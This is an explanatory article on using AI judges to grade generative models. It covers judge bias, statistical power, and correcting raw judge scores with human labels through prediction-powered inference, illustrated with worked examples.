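# AI judges in the evaluation of generative models: statistical power, bias and correction with human labels

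## What an AI judge measures, and its two kinds of error

An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of a generative model, a system that produces text, computer code, images or other media on request. A program can check some outputs, such as code, by running tests. No such test exists for an essay, a legal memo or a reply to a customer, so companies and researchers have traditionally asked people to grade them. Because people are slow and expensive, they can use an AI judge instead. The judge receives the request, the output and some description of a good answer, and returns a grade.

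Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential example, prompted the judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10 or to compare two models' answers. By 2026 the method was routine, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) lists model-based graders with code checks and human graders as the ordinary tools of evaluation. Code checks are fast and reproducible but can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended answers, but their grades vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against human grades.

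AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, used a judge to grade 2,304 reports for $629, about 27 cents each. The human check on the judge covered only 12 reports but took ten PhD-level annotators, who graded 3,695 report-criterion pairs. Two annotators labelled each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements.

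The cost of a human label depends on who gives it. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgment. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) estimates that labeling a TikTok comment costs about 8 cents with a crowdworker and a tenth of a cent with a language model.

At such prices an evaluator may let a judge grade ten thousand outputs and pay people to label two hundred. The average of ten thousand grades varies very little from sample to sample, but it may not measure the right thing. Fiedler (2026) observes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that researchers routinely treat raw judge scores as measurements of quality, without a correction or a margin of error.

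### Items, labels and scores

A test item is a prompt, such as a question, a task or a request for a picture. The evaluated model responds with an output. The human label is the trusted grade of that output, and by convention it counts as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this convention explicit in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they assume that people agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements. The judge grades the same output, and ideally its grade matches the human label.

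An evaluator wants to know the true score, θ, which is the average human label the evaluated model would get over the whole population of test items, including those not in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, models the questions in a test as random draws from such a population, which is unseen and in principle infinite. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The true score is of the second kind. The evaluator has the raw judge score, which is the uncorrected average of the judge's grades. Below, N is the number of items with judge grades only, and n is the number with human labels.

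The simplest grade is pass or fail, where each label is 1 or 0 and θ is the share of outputs that people would pass. Pairwise comparison also gives labels of 1 or 0. People see the answers of models A and B to the same prompt and choose the better one. A choice for A counts as 1 and a choice for B as 0, so θ is A's win rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use a single yes/no framework for question answering, for these "arena" contests and for safety tests, where the label indicates whether a response is safe.

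Describing the errors of a judge that grades from 1 to 6 takes a table of probabilities, because the judge can turn a human 5 into a 4, a 3 or any other grade. Lee and colleagues simulated such a judge on 1,000 conference papers and gave it a tendency toward the middle of the scale, which real judges also show. It rated about 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and about 40 "strong reject" when the true number was 50. The judge's average rating, calculated from their counts, still matches the true average of 3.55, because the errors on the two sides of the middle cancel. On a batch of mostly excellent papers, the errors would not cancel, and the judge's average would be too low.

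Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out that their theory holds for any cheap score that stands in for an expensive one, including crowdworkers' grades in place of experts' grades. The same arithmetic therefore applies when a model grades images, speech or video instead of text. The rest of this section uses pass/fail grades because they have the shortest formulas.

### Random error

Any average over a finite sample misses the population value by some random amount. The standard error is the typical size of that miss. For pass/fail grades with average s over N items, it is

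√( s(1 − s) / N ),

so it shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and an evaluator who wants to halve it needs four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above. Coverage is how often such an interval contains the true value over many repetitions of the whole exercise, and for a sound 95% interval it is 95%.

Random error has several sources. The test items are only a sample of those that could have been used. The evaluated model may also answer the same item well on one attempt and badly on the next, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of items. A judge that grades inconsistently adds some noise too. Using more independent items reduces the error from all these sources, and a judge makes items cheap to grade.

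### Judge bias

A judge's bias is its expected raw score minus the true score. Adding items does not reduce this bias and, as Schultzberg (2026) remarks in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, only makes a biased conclusion more precise.

Two probabilities describe the source of the bias. The judge's sensitivity, q1, is the probability that it passes a correct output, and its specificity, q0, is the probability that it fails an incorrect one. Medical testing uses the same terms for how often a test correctly identifies sick and healthy people.

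The expected raw score follows by counting passes. A share θ of the outputs are correct, and the judge passes a fraction q1 of them, which contributes θ·q1. The remaining share, 1 − θ, are incorrect. The judge fails a fraction q0 of these and wrongly passes the rest, which contributes (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Together:

expected raw score = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Subtracting θ leaves the judge bias:

judge bias = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

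This is the share of outputs the judge passes wrongly minus the share it fails wrongly. Only incorrect outputs can produce a wrongful pass, and a weak model supplies plenty of them, so its score comes out too high. A strong model has few incorrect outputs and many correct ones for the judge to fail by mistake, so its score comes out too low. The two kinds of mistake balance at one value of the true score, (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1). Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity 0.70, for which the balance point is 0.75:

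| True score θ | Expected raw judge score | Judge bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

From top to bottom of the table the true score rises by 0.70 and the raw score by only 0.42. The ratio, 0.6, is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. Statisticians call this number Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. A judge that passes everything, for instance, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and gives every model the same perfect score. In terms of J the formula becomes a straight line:

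expected raw score = (1 − q0) + J·θ.

The formula holds by definition for any single model, but the pattern across the table also requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same for every model.

The same formula applies to win rates. Sensitivity is then how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer model A, and specificity is how often it agrees when they prefer model B. If both are 0.80, a true win rate of 0.70 for model A gives an expected raw rate of 0.62, because the judge's errors move the rate toward 0.50. The effect also appeared when Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini judge contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. The raw win rates were inaccurate for all six models they studied.

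Two other common summaries of a judge are agreement and correlation. Agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same grade. Correlation, ρ, measures how closely judge grades and human labels move together across items, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. At a true score of 0.60, the judge in the table agrees with people on 82% of items and has a correlation with them of about 0.62.

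### A worked example

In this example, the same judge grades N = 10,000 outputs from a model whose true score is 0.60, and people separately label n = 200 outputs.

The raw judge score centres on 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66. Its standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 10,000), or about 0.005, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.651 to 0.669. The true score of 0.60 is more than twelve standard errors below the centre. The average of the human labels centres on the true score, but its standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 0.035. A typical 95% interval for that average runs from 0.53 to 0.67, which contains the true score but is much wider.

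A larger judged sample makes the interval worse:

| Items the judge grades | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the true score, 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.567 to 0.753 | about 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.631 to 0.689 | about 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.651 to 0.669 | practically 0% |

With 100 items, the interval is wide enough that it can still contain the true score despite the bias, but with 10,000 it narrows around the wrong value. Lee and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated this judge on 1,000 items, 10,000 times, at 21 true scores. The raw interval's coverage was near zero at all but a few of those scores. The exceptions must be around 0.75, where the bias vanishes.

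For measuring how good this one model is, 10,000 judge grades are about as accurate as 66 human labels. The judge's raw score is typically off by about 0.06, counting bias and random error together, and the average of 66 human labels has a standard error of the same size.

### Comparing two models

Evaluators often care less about a model's score than about whether a new version beats the old one. To test this, they divide the difference between the two scores by its standard error and report a real difference if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The false-positive rate is the probability of reporting a difference where none exists, and the 1.96 cut-off sets it at 5%. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a difference that does exist, and it rises with the size of the difference and of the sample. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that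 comparisons with too little power were widespread in language research well before AI judges came into use.

Suppose a second model has a true score of 0.63, and the judge errs at the same rates on both models' outputs. The second model's expected raw score is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.678. The true gap of 0.03 between the models is multiplied by J, which reduces it to 0.018 in the expected raw scores. Schultzberg derives the general result that a judge that is equally accurate on both versions of a product multiplies every true difference by J, so the difference keeps its sign as long as J is above zero.

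The smaller gap is still easy to detect because the random error shrinks by a larger factor than the gap does. With 10,000 judge grades per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0067. The gap is 2.7 times that, and the test detects it about 77% of the time. With 200 human labels per model, the gap is the full 0.03, but its standard error is about 0.049. The gap is then 0.6 times the standard error, and the test detects a difference about 9% of the time, with the wrong model ahead in roughly one in twenty of those detections.

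These figures treat the two samples as independent. In practice both models usually answer the same items, and Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which removes the noise caused by differences in item difficulty. If the human labels for the two models correlate at 0.5, a value Miller uses for illustration, and the judge's mistakes on one model are unrelated to its mistakes on the other, power rises to about 85% for the judge and 14% for the human labels, so the judge still has more power.

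People would have to label about 3,850 outputs per model to match the judge's 77% in the unpaired comparison. This is the effective sample size of the judge's grades in that comparison, meaning the number of human labels that would give the same precision. It equals 10,000 × ρ², where ρ is the correlation, 0.62. When a judge errs equally on both models, each of its grades is worth ρ² of a human label in a comparison.

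Reaching the conventional target of 80% power with human labels alone would take about 4,100 labels per model, or about $65,000 at the lawyers' rate in *JudgmentBench*. Miller calculates that 969 questions would be enough to detect a gap of the same size, but that figure assumes paired, finely graded scores with little noise.

So the same 10,000 grades are about as informative as 66 human labels for estimating how good a model is, and as 3,850 for determining which of two models is better. Much of the disagreement over AI judges depends on which of these an evaluator needs to know. The larger figure assumes that the judge is equally lenient toward both models. If it is slightly more lenient toward one, it will create a false gap between their scores, and the large sample will make that gap look certain. Even when the assumption holds, an evaluator who does not know J will report a real improvement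 of 3 points as 1.8.

### Four responses

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between a small set of human labels, which gives a high-variance estimate, and a large set of judge grades, which gives a biased one. Evaluators have four ways of dealing with this trade-off.

- They can use the judge's scores as they are, on the ground that errors which fall equally on all models leave the order of the models intact.
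- They can have people label a random sample of the same model's outputs, called the calibration set, and use it to estimate the judge bias and subtract it from the raw score, a method known as prediction-powered inference (PPI).
- They can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once, recover true scores by solving the formula above for θ (the Rogan–Gladen correction), and reuse the two rates on later models.
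- They can spend the money on human labels instead, since, as Dorner and colleagues prove, a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can save at most half of them.

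## The case for using judge scores without correction

Researchers routinely report raw judge scores, and they have a sound statistical argument for doing so. An estimate with a modest bias and almost no random error can be closer to the truth than an unbiased estimate from a few human labels.

### When a biased estimate is more accurate

Statisticians combine the two kinds of error in the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the true score over many repetitions of the evaluation:

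mean squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the square of the standard error. Each miss is the sum of the bias, which is the same every time, and a random part that averages zero. Squaring that sum produces bias², the square of the random part, and a product of the two, which averages out to zero.

The judge in the running example has a bias of 0.06 on a model whose true score is 0.60. With 10,000 grades, its mean squared error is 0.06² + 0.0047² = 0.00362, more than 99% of it from bias. An average of n human labels has no bias and a variance of 0.24/n. The two mean squared errors are equal when n is 0.24/0.00362, or about 66, as in the worked example. With 30 labels, the human average has a typical error of 0.089, compared with 0.060 for the judge, so the judge is more accurate. With 200 labels, the human average is more accurate.

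The break-even point varies widely for the same judge, because its bias depends on the true score:

| True score θ | Judge bias | Human labels that match 10,000 judge grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.22 | about 3 |
| 0.40 | +0.14 | about 12 |
| 0.60 | +0.06 | about 66 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 | −0.06 | about 25 |

For a weak model, about a dozen human labels give a better estimate than 10,000 judge grades. Adding more grades hardly changes this. At a true score of 0.60, a million judge grades would raise the break-even point only from 66 human labels to 67. The evaluator also can't tell which row of the table applies, because the true score isn't known in advance.

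### Evidence from machine translation

*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) made this argument for automatic metrics before AI judges existed. These metrics are programs that score a machine translation against a human reference translation. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two translations share, and BERTScore uses a small language model to compare their meaning. Wei and Jia described human ratings as unbiased but high-variance estimates of a system's quality, and metric scores as biased but low-variance estimates. They measured how often each leads to choosing the worse of two systems.

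Wei and Jia used data from the 2016 to 2019 rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition. The data covered 261 systems, which they matched within each year and language pair to form 1,324 pairs. Crowdworkers and researchers had rated each system's translations from 0 to 100, with roughly 1,300 to 5,600 ratings per system. Wei and Jia resampled these ratings 10,000 times to separate a metric's chance errors from those that would remain even with unlimited translations.

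BERTScore's result differed from the human evaluation's in 10.2% of comparisons and BLEU's in 14.1%. Repeating the human evaluation would have given a different result in 6.5%. Most of the metrics' error was bias, since even with unlimited translations BERTScore would pick the wrong system in 8.6% of pairs and BLEU in 12.7%. The analysis assumes that human ratings are unbiased, so their error comes only from chance and rises as the number of ratings falls. At about 600 ratings per system, the human error rate equalled BERTScore's, and with fewer ratings BERTScore was more accurate.

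Metrics also had an advantage when two systems were close in quality. Wei and Jia calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point out of 100 takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from an ideal annotator who always gives a sentence its correct score. The top five Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were within 3 points of each other. Wei and Jia conclude that when researchers compare nearly identical systems, "metrics may be our only insight into system performance". In more than half of the pairs where human ratings showed no statistically significant difference, BERTScore did show one, although a significant difference can still be in the wrong direction.

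The advantage did not carry over to summarization. On 136 pairs of summarization systems, the best metrics disagreed with expert ratings 29.6% of the time and BERTScore 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. These errors were again almost entirely due to bias. Wei and Jia also assumed that the human ratings were unbiased, while noting that asking raters about grammar had produced a different ranking of the same systems than asking about meaning. Current AI judges are much stronger graders than BLEU or BERTScore, which should raise the break-even point above 600, but we can't tell by how much from results on translation metrics.

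Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for a class of automatic scores that includes AI judges. They consider such scores worth using but not reliable enough to use alone, so they favour combining them with human labels.

### Rankings need only differences

A bias shared by all models matters less when the aim is to rank them. For two models A and B,

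expected raw gap = true gap + (bias on A − bias on B).

If the judge adds the same amount to every model's score, the bias cancels when two models are compared, and the raw gap between their scores is correct. If the judge instead has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the raw gap is smaller than the true gap but the models stay in the same order, as in the running example, where the true scores are 0.63 and 0.60.

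Wei and Jia evaluate an estimate by how often it puts the better model ahead, and by that standard the judge then does far better than a small human sample. The better model comes out ahead more than 99% of the time with 10,000 judge grades per model, but only about 73% of the time with 200 human labels per model. An evaluator choosing between two prompts, or deciding which of ten models to deploy, may need only the ranking.

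*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* offers some supporting evidence from real AI judges. It plots the average win rates of six models as judged by AI and by people, and the two sets of curves are close. The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which often gave poor answers, to GPT-4, then the strongest available. Models that far apart are easier to rank than two versions of one product.

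### Agreement with people

Human labels vary too. If two people often disagree about which answer is better, an evaluator can't reasonably expect a judge to agree with everyone, and a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other seems a fair substitute for a human labeler.

The best-known evidence comes from the same 2023 study, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When voters who disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its judgment, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

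A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it matches the majority view more often than they do. Suppose each question has a majority answer and all graders depart from it independently. If two people agree 81% of the time, each matches the majority about 89% of the time, and a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time matches it about 94% of the time. On these assumptions, one GPT-4 vote is a better label than one human vote. The calculation fails if the judge's errors are systematic, for instance if it favors longer answers.

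Agreement also ranged from about 70% when GPT-4 compared closely matched models to nearly 100% when the models were far apart. The overall figure of 85% therefore overstates how well the judge does on the closest comparisons.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later work has compared newer judges with human graders on other tasks. RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested several ways of grading with a language model and got the best results from the simplest, a single prompt with one scoring guide. In several cases this method was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026) in which AI judges rated empathy in text conversations better than crowdworkers did. Because both results compare AI judges with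 nonexperts, they support replacing crowdworkers more than they support replacing lawyers or doctors.

### Speed, cost and noise

Many evaluations have to run more often than people can label. A team that changes its product every day wants to know by the next morning whether the latest version is worse. Detecting the running example's 3-point gap reliably would take about 4,100 human labels per version, every day. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and recommends judges because they allow "scalable benchmarks and fast iterations". Translation researchers relied on BLEU for the same reason. Wei and Jia point out that BLEU let researchers search through more model designs and settings than people could feasibly have evaluated.

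Human labels also contain noise. In the WMT data, 600 ordinary ratings were about as informative as 300 from the ideal annotator, which implies that roughly half of the variance in the ratings came from people scoring the same translation differently, and the other half from real differences between translations. Small human evaluations can therefore go wrong by chance. In the 2020 competition, the first human evaluation of one pair of systems contradicted most of the metrics, but a second one supported them.

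### How evaluators use judges in practice

According to Arawjo, researchers typically begin by having people grade a small sample of the outputs. They compare these grades with the judge's and report a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the two agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If agreement is high, they run their statistical tests on the judge's scores as though people had given them. Arawjo found this pattern in papers at major conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction.

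In Arawjo's illustration, a researcher has 1,000 people write essays with three writing tools. An AI judge grades all the essays, and people grade a subset. The researcher reports a kappa of 0.7, which by convention counts as "substantial agreement", and then compares the tools using the judge's scores alone. Arawjo opposes this practice because high agreement does not prevent false positives. Arawjo does not blame anyone for it, though, since few researchers in these fields knew of the alternatives. Two widely used industry tools, Weave and promptfoo, also gave no measure of uncertainty, and Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, drew bar charts without error bars.

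*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16.0% of 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers, reviewed by 29 experts, came from six leading conferences, and nearly all dated from 2020 to 2024. An AI judge did at least some of the scoring in 17.1% of them and all of it in 3.1%, while human ratings played some part in 13.0%. The review does not show how many of the judge-based benchmarks reported uncertainty. Most of the 445 papers scored answers by exact matching, so the neglect of statistics is common across the field, not just among papers that use AI judges.

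The review itself used the validate-then-trust approach. Bean and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against human decisions on 50 papers, then used it to narrow 2,189 candidate papers to 522. Experts read the 522, so they could remove papers the model had wrongly kept but not recover those it had wrongly dropped. Uncorrected model output is a reasonable choice in a case like this, because reading all 2,189 papers would have meant four times the work and a few missing papers would do little harm to the conclusions.

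### Official guidance

Government bodies began to publish advice on automated evaluation in 2026. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who test language models. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft also describes automated benchmarks as less effective for subjective tasks, where evaluators most need a judge.

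In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. For example, if a model passes 83 of 100 questions, the evaluator should also report a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The institute treats judge error as a separate problem. A judge that counts how often a model refuses requests may systematically misclassify its answers, so evaluators should have people check some outputs and disclose how much checking they did.

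The most detailed advice on judges is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The network values automated grading for its scale and consistency, and recommends using the same grader and criteria for every model. It says evaluators should validate the judge against human judgments on a representative sample and report the uncertainty of their results. They "may also consider" several judges, a measure of agreement, or prediction-powered inference. Because correction with prediction-powered inference is optional, an evaluator can follow the network's advice and still report raw scores.

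A report that pairs raw judge scores with a validation study could still mislead, because an interval calculated from those scores reflects only random error. The judge's agreement with people would appear separately, so readers would have to guess how far the interval might be off.

### What the view assumes

The case for using raw scores to measure a single model depends on the judge's bias being small compared with the precision the decision requires. If a company launches only models scoring above 0.65, the bias would lead it to launch the model in the running example, whose raw score is about 0.66. The same bias would not change the decision if the threshold were 0.50.

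Using uncorrected judge scores to compare models assumes that the judge's bias is the same for each model, or at least that the biases differ by less than the true gap between the models. If the better model leads by 3 points but the judge is 4 points more generous to the other, the worse model scores higher. Agreement with human labels is not enough to show whether either assumption holds, because it counts wrongful passes and wrongful fails alike, while the bias depends on how much more often one occurs than the other.

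## The case for correcting the judge with a random sample of human labels

Human labels can show how much more often a judge wrongly passes outputs than wrongly fails them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses these labels to correct the judge's raw score, not only to check its agreement with people. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends keeping the human label as the target and treating the judge's grades as additional information about it.

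### Subtracting the measured bias

PPI takes four steps.

1. The judge grades N outputs of the evaluated model, and the evaluator averages the grades.
2. People label n more outputs from the same model, on items drawn at random from the same population. This is the calibration set.
3. The judge grades the calibration set too. The evaluator takes the judge's grade minus the human label for each output and averages these differences, which gives the measured judge bias.
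4. The evaluator subtracts the measured bias from the average in step 1.

As a formula:

PPI estimate = (average judge grade on the N items) − (average of judge grade minus human label on the n items).

In the running example, the judge has graded 10,000 outputs and people have labelled 200. The judge now grades those 200 as well, so the total number of judged items, T, is 10,200. On average, the calibration set would come out like this:

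| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 24 | 132 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 56 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge wrongly passes 24 outputs and wrongly fails 12, so its measured bias is (24 − 12)/200 = 0.06. Its raw score on the 10,000 outputs is about 0.66, and subtracting 0.06 gives the true score of 0.60. A real calibration set will differ from this table by chance. If the judge wrongly passed 28 outputs and wrongly failed 10, the measured bias would be 0.09 and the corrected score would be 0.57.

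### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let G be the judge's grade of a randomly chosen output and H the human label of the same output. Writing E for the expected value, the expected PPI estimate is

E[G] − (E[G] − E[H])
= E[H] = θ.

The judge's expected grade cancels, whatever it is. Dorner and colleagues give essentially this proof, which doesn't require the judge to be accurate. It holds even if the judge favours long answers or grades by flipping a coin. If the judge passes everything, its raw score is 1 and its measured bias is 1 minus the average human label, so the PPI estimate is exactly the average human label, the same as it would be without the judge.

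The proof requires E[G] to be the same in both samples, so the calibration set must be a random sample from the same population, and the same judge, with the same instructions, must grade both sets. The proof also assumes that the human labels are correct.

### The random error that correction brings back

The N items and the n items are separate samples, so the variances of their averages add up:

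variance of the PPI estimate = Var(G)/N + Var(G − H)/n.

In the running example, Var(G) is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244, which is negligible once divided by 10,000. The difference G − H is +1 on the 12% of outputs that the judge passes wrongly, −1 on the 6% that it fails wrongly, and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764, and dividing by 200 gives 0.00088. The standard error of the corrected score is the square root of the sum of these two quotients, or 0.030.

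The corrected estimate's standard error of 0.030 is a modest improvement on the 0.035 from the human labels alone, and about six times the raw judge score's 0.005. More than 97% of the variance comes from the 200 labelled items, so having the judge grade a million outputs instead of 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.030. Halving it would take about four times as many human labels, just as it would without a judge.

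Correction removes the judge's bias but gives up most of its precision. It can still improve decisions. The company in the previous section launches only models that score above 0.65, so launching this model, whose true score is 0.60, would be a mistake. The company would make that mistake about 98% of the time with the raw judge score, about 7% with 200 human labels alone, about 5% with PPI, and about 3% with the weighting described next.

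### Weighting the judge

Plain PPI takes the judge's grades at full strength. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, let the evaluator turn them down with a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = (average H on n items) + λ × (average G on N items − average G on n items).

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the average human label. Suppose the judge passes 70% of the calibration set but only 66% of the larger sample. The calibration set probably contains a higher share of good outputs than the larger sample, so the human average is probably too high, and with λ at 0.63 the formula lowers it by 0.025. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so the expected adjustment is zero and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ.

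The best λ is the one that minimizes the variance, which is

Var(H)/n − 2λ·Cov(G, H)/n + λ²·Var(G)·(1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance of the human average, and the last is the noise in the two judge averages. The middle term reduces the total. Cov(G, H) is the covariance of grades and labels, which is positive when outputs with higher grades tend to have higher labels. In that case, a calibration set that flatters the model in people's eyes usually flatters it in the judge's too, and the two errors partly cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

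best λ = Cov(G, H) / [Var(G)·(1 + n/N)].

Putting this back into the variance, and using ρ² = Cov(G, H)²/[Var(G)·Var(H)], gives

smallest variance = (Var(H)/n) × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)].

The factor 1 − n/T is the share of judged items that have no human label. An average of m human labels has variance Var(H)/m, so the corrected estimate is as precise as

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)]

human labels without a judge. When the judge grades far more items than people do, this is close to n/(1 − ρ²).

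In the running example, Cov(G, H) = J·θ(1 − θ) = 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144. Therefore ρ² = 0.144²/(0.2244 × 0.24) ≈ 0.385, and the best λ is 0.144/(0.2244 × 1.02) ≈ 0.63.

| Weight λ | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels alone) | 0.035 | 0.532 to 0.668 | 200 |
| 0.63 (best weight) | 0.027 | 0.546 to 0.654 | about 320 |
| 1 (plain PPI) | 0.030 | 0.541 to 0.659 | about 265 |

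The judge's 10,000 grades are thus worth about 120 extra human labels.

Chen and colleagues show that, for pass/fail grades, the best weight λ is the human pass rate among outputs the judge passes minus the rate among those it fails, multiplied by N/T. People would pass 82% of the outputs that this judge passes and 18% of those it fails, so the best λ is about 0.64 × N/T. Plain PPI gives the judge's grades too much weight because it treats the difference in pass rates as 1.

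The variance is a parabola in λ, so any λ between 0 and twice the best weight gives a lower variance than human labels alone (λ = 0). If the best weight is below 0.5, plain PPI (λ = 1) falls outside that range and is less precise than human labels alone. Small errors in λ have little effect on the standard error. In the example, using λ = 0.5 instead of 0.63 raises it only from 0.0273 to 0.0277. The Python package ppi_py estimates λ from the data unless the user sets it.

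For pass/fail grades, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the grades and labels has a smaller variance than PPI with the best weight. On finer scales, other methods can do better, because a single weight treats each extra point from the judge as the same increase in the human score. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted outputs into three grades. The average true quality was 1 in the lowest grade, 2 in the middle one and anything from 3 to 9 in the top one. All the corrected estimates had roughly the right coverage, but when the top grade was far better than the others, estimating the average human score separately for each grade gave narrower intervals than PPI++.

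### Constant bias is cheap to correct, and noise is not

The effective sample size depends on how strongly the judge's grades correlate with human labels across outputs, not on the size of the judge's bias.

Suppose two judges score essays from 0 to 100. Human scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the sample sizes are again 10,000 and 200. One judge scores every essay exactly 15 points too high. The other is right on average, but its score for a single essay is typically 20 points too high or too low, regardless of the essay's quality.

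| Judge | Typical error of the raw average | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Always 15 points too high | 15 | 0.2 |
| Right on average, but noisy | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Human labels alone give a standard error of 1.4. An evaluator should prefer the noisy judge when reporting raw scores, but the judge with the constant bias when correcting them. The constant error is 15 points on every essay, so a single labelled essay would be enough to measure it exactly. The noisy judge's errors average zero, but they vary between essays, so 200 labelled essays give only a rough estimate of that average.

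A pass/fail judge can't have the same error on every output, since an output that people pass already has the highest possible grade. Its bias always comes from mistakes scattered across outputs, and these increase the number of human labels needed for correction. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 18% of outputs. If half of those mistakes were wrongful passes and half wrongful fails, its bias would be zero, but Var(G − H) would rise slightly, from 0.1764 to 0.18.

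Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased judge may be no help. Suppose a model's true score is 0.90 and the judge passes a random 90% of its outputs. The raw score is right on average, and the judge agrees with people on 82% of outputs, as in the running example. But ρ is zero, so the effective sample size is just n, and plain PPI would double the variance. An evaluator who knew that the bias was zero could use the raw score, but finding that out takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

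### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers who run simulations have long used a technique called control variates. To estimate the average of one quantity, they also measure a related quantity whose average they already know, and adjust for the difference between its sample average and the known one. In PPI, the judge's grade is the related quantity, and the N extra items give a close estimate of its average. Chaganty, Mussman and Liang applied control variates to automatic scores for language systems in 2018, using a method that Dorner and colleagues describe as essentially equivalent to PPI. The automatic scores available then were weak, so the method saved only about 10% of the labels.

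Statisticians who work on missing data derived the same correction in a different way. They would treat the N items as cases whose human label is missing. Kim uses a "doubly robust" estimator from that field, which predicts each missing label and then corrects the predictions with the available labels. The estimator is valid if either the model that predicts labels or the model that gives each item's chance of having a label is right. Since the evaluator decides which items people label, those chances are known, and the estimate is valid even if the judge predicts badly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that, for an average score, an estimator of this type is PPI with λ set to N/T, which is 0.98 in the running example.

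The name "prediction-powered inference" comes from an article that Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in *Science* in 2023. They wanted to let scientists in fields such as genomics and ecology use machine-learning predictions without having to trust them. PPI++ added the tuning weight and faster computation later that year.

### Planning the number of labels

The effective sample size can also be worked out in reverse. If a study needs the precision of m human labels, the judge can grade T items, and a pilot study supplies a value for ρ², then people must label

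n = m(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²·m/T)

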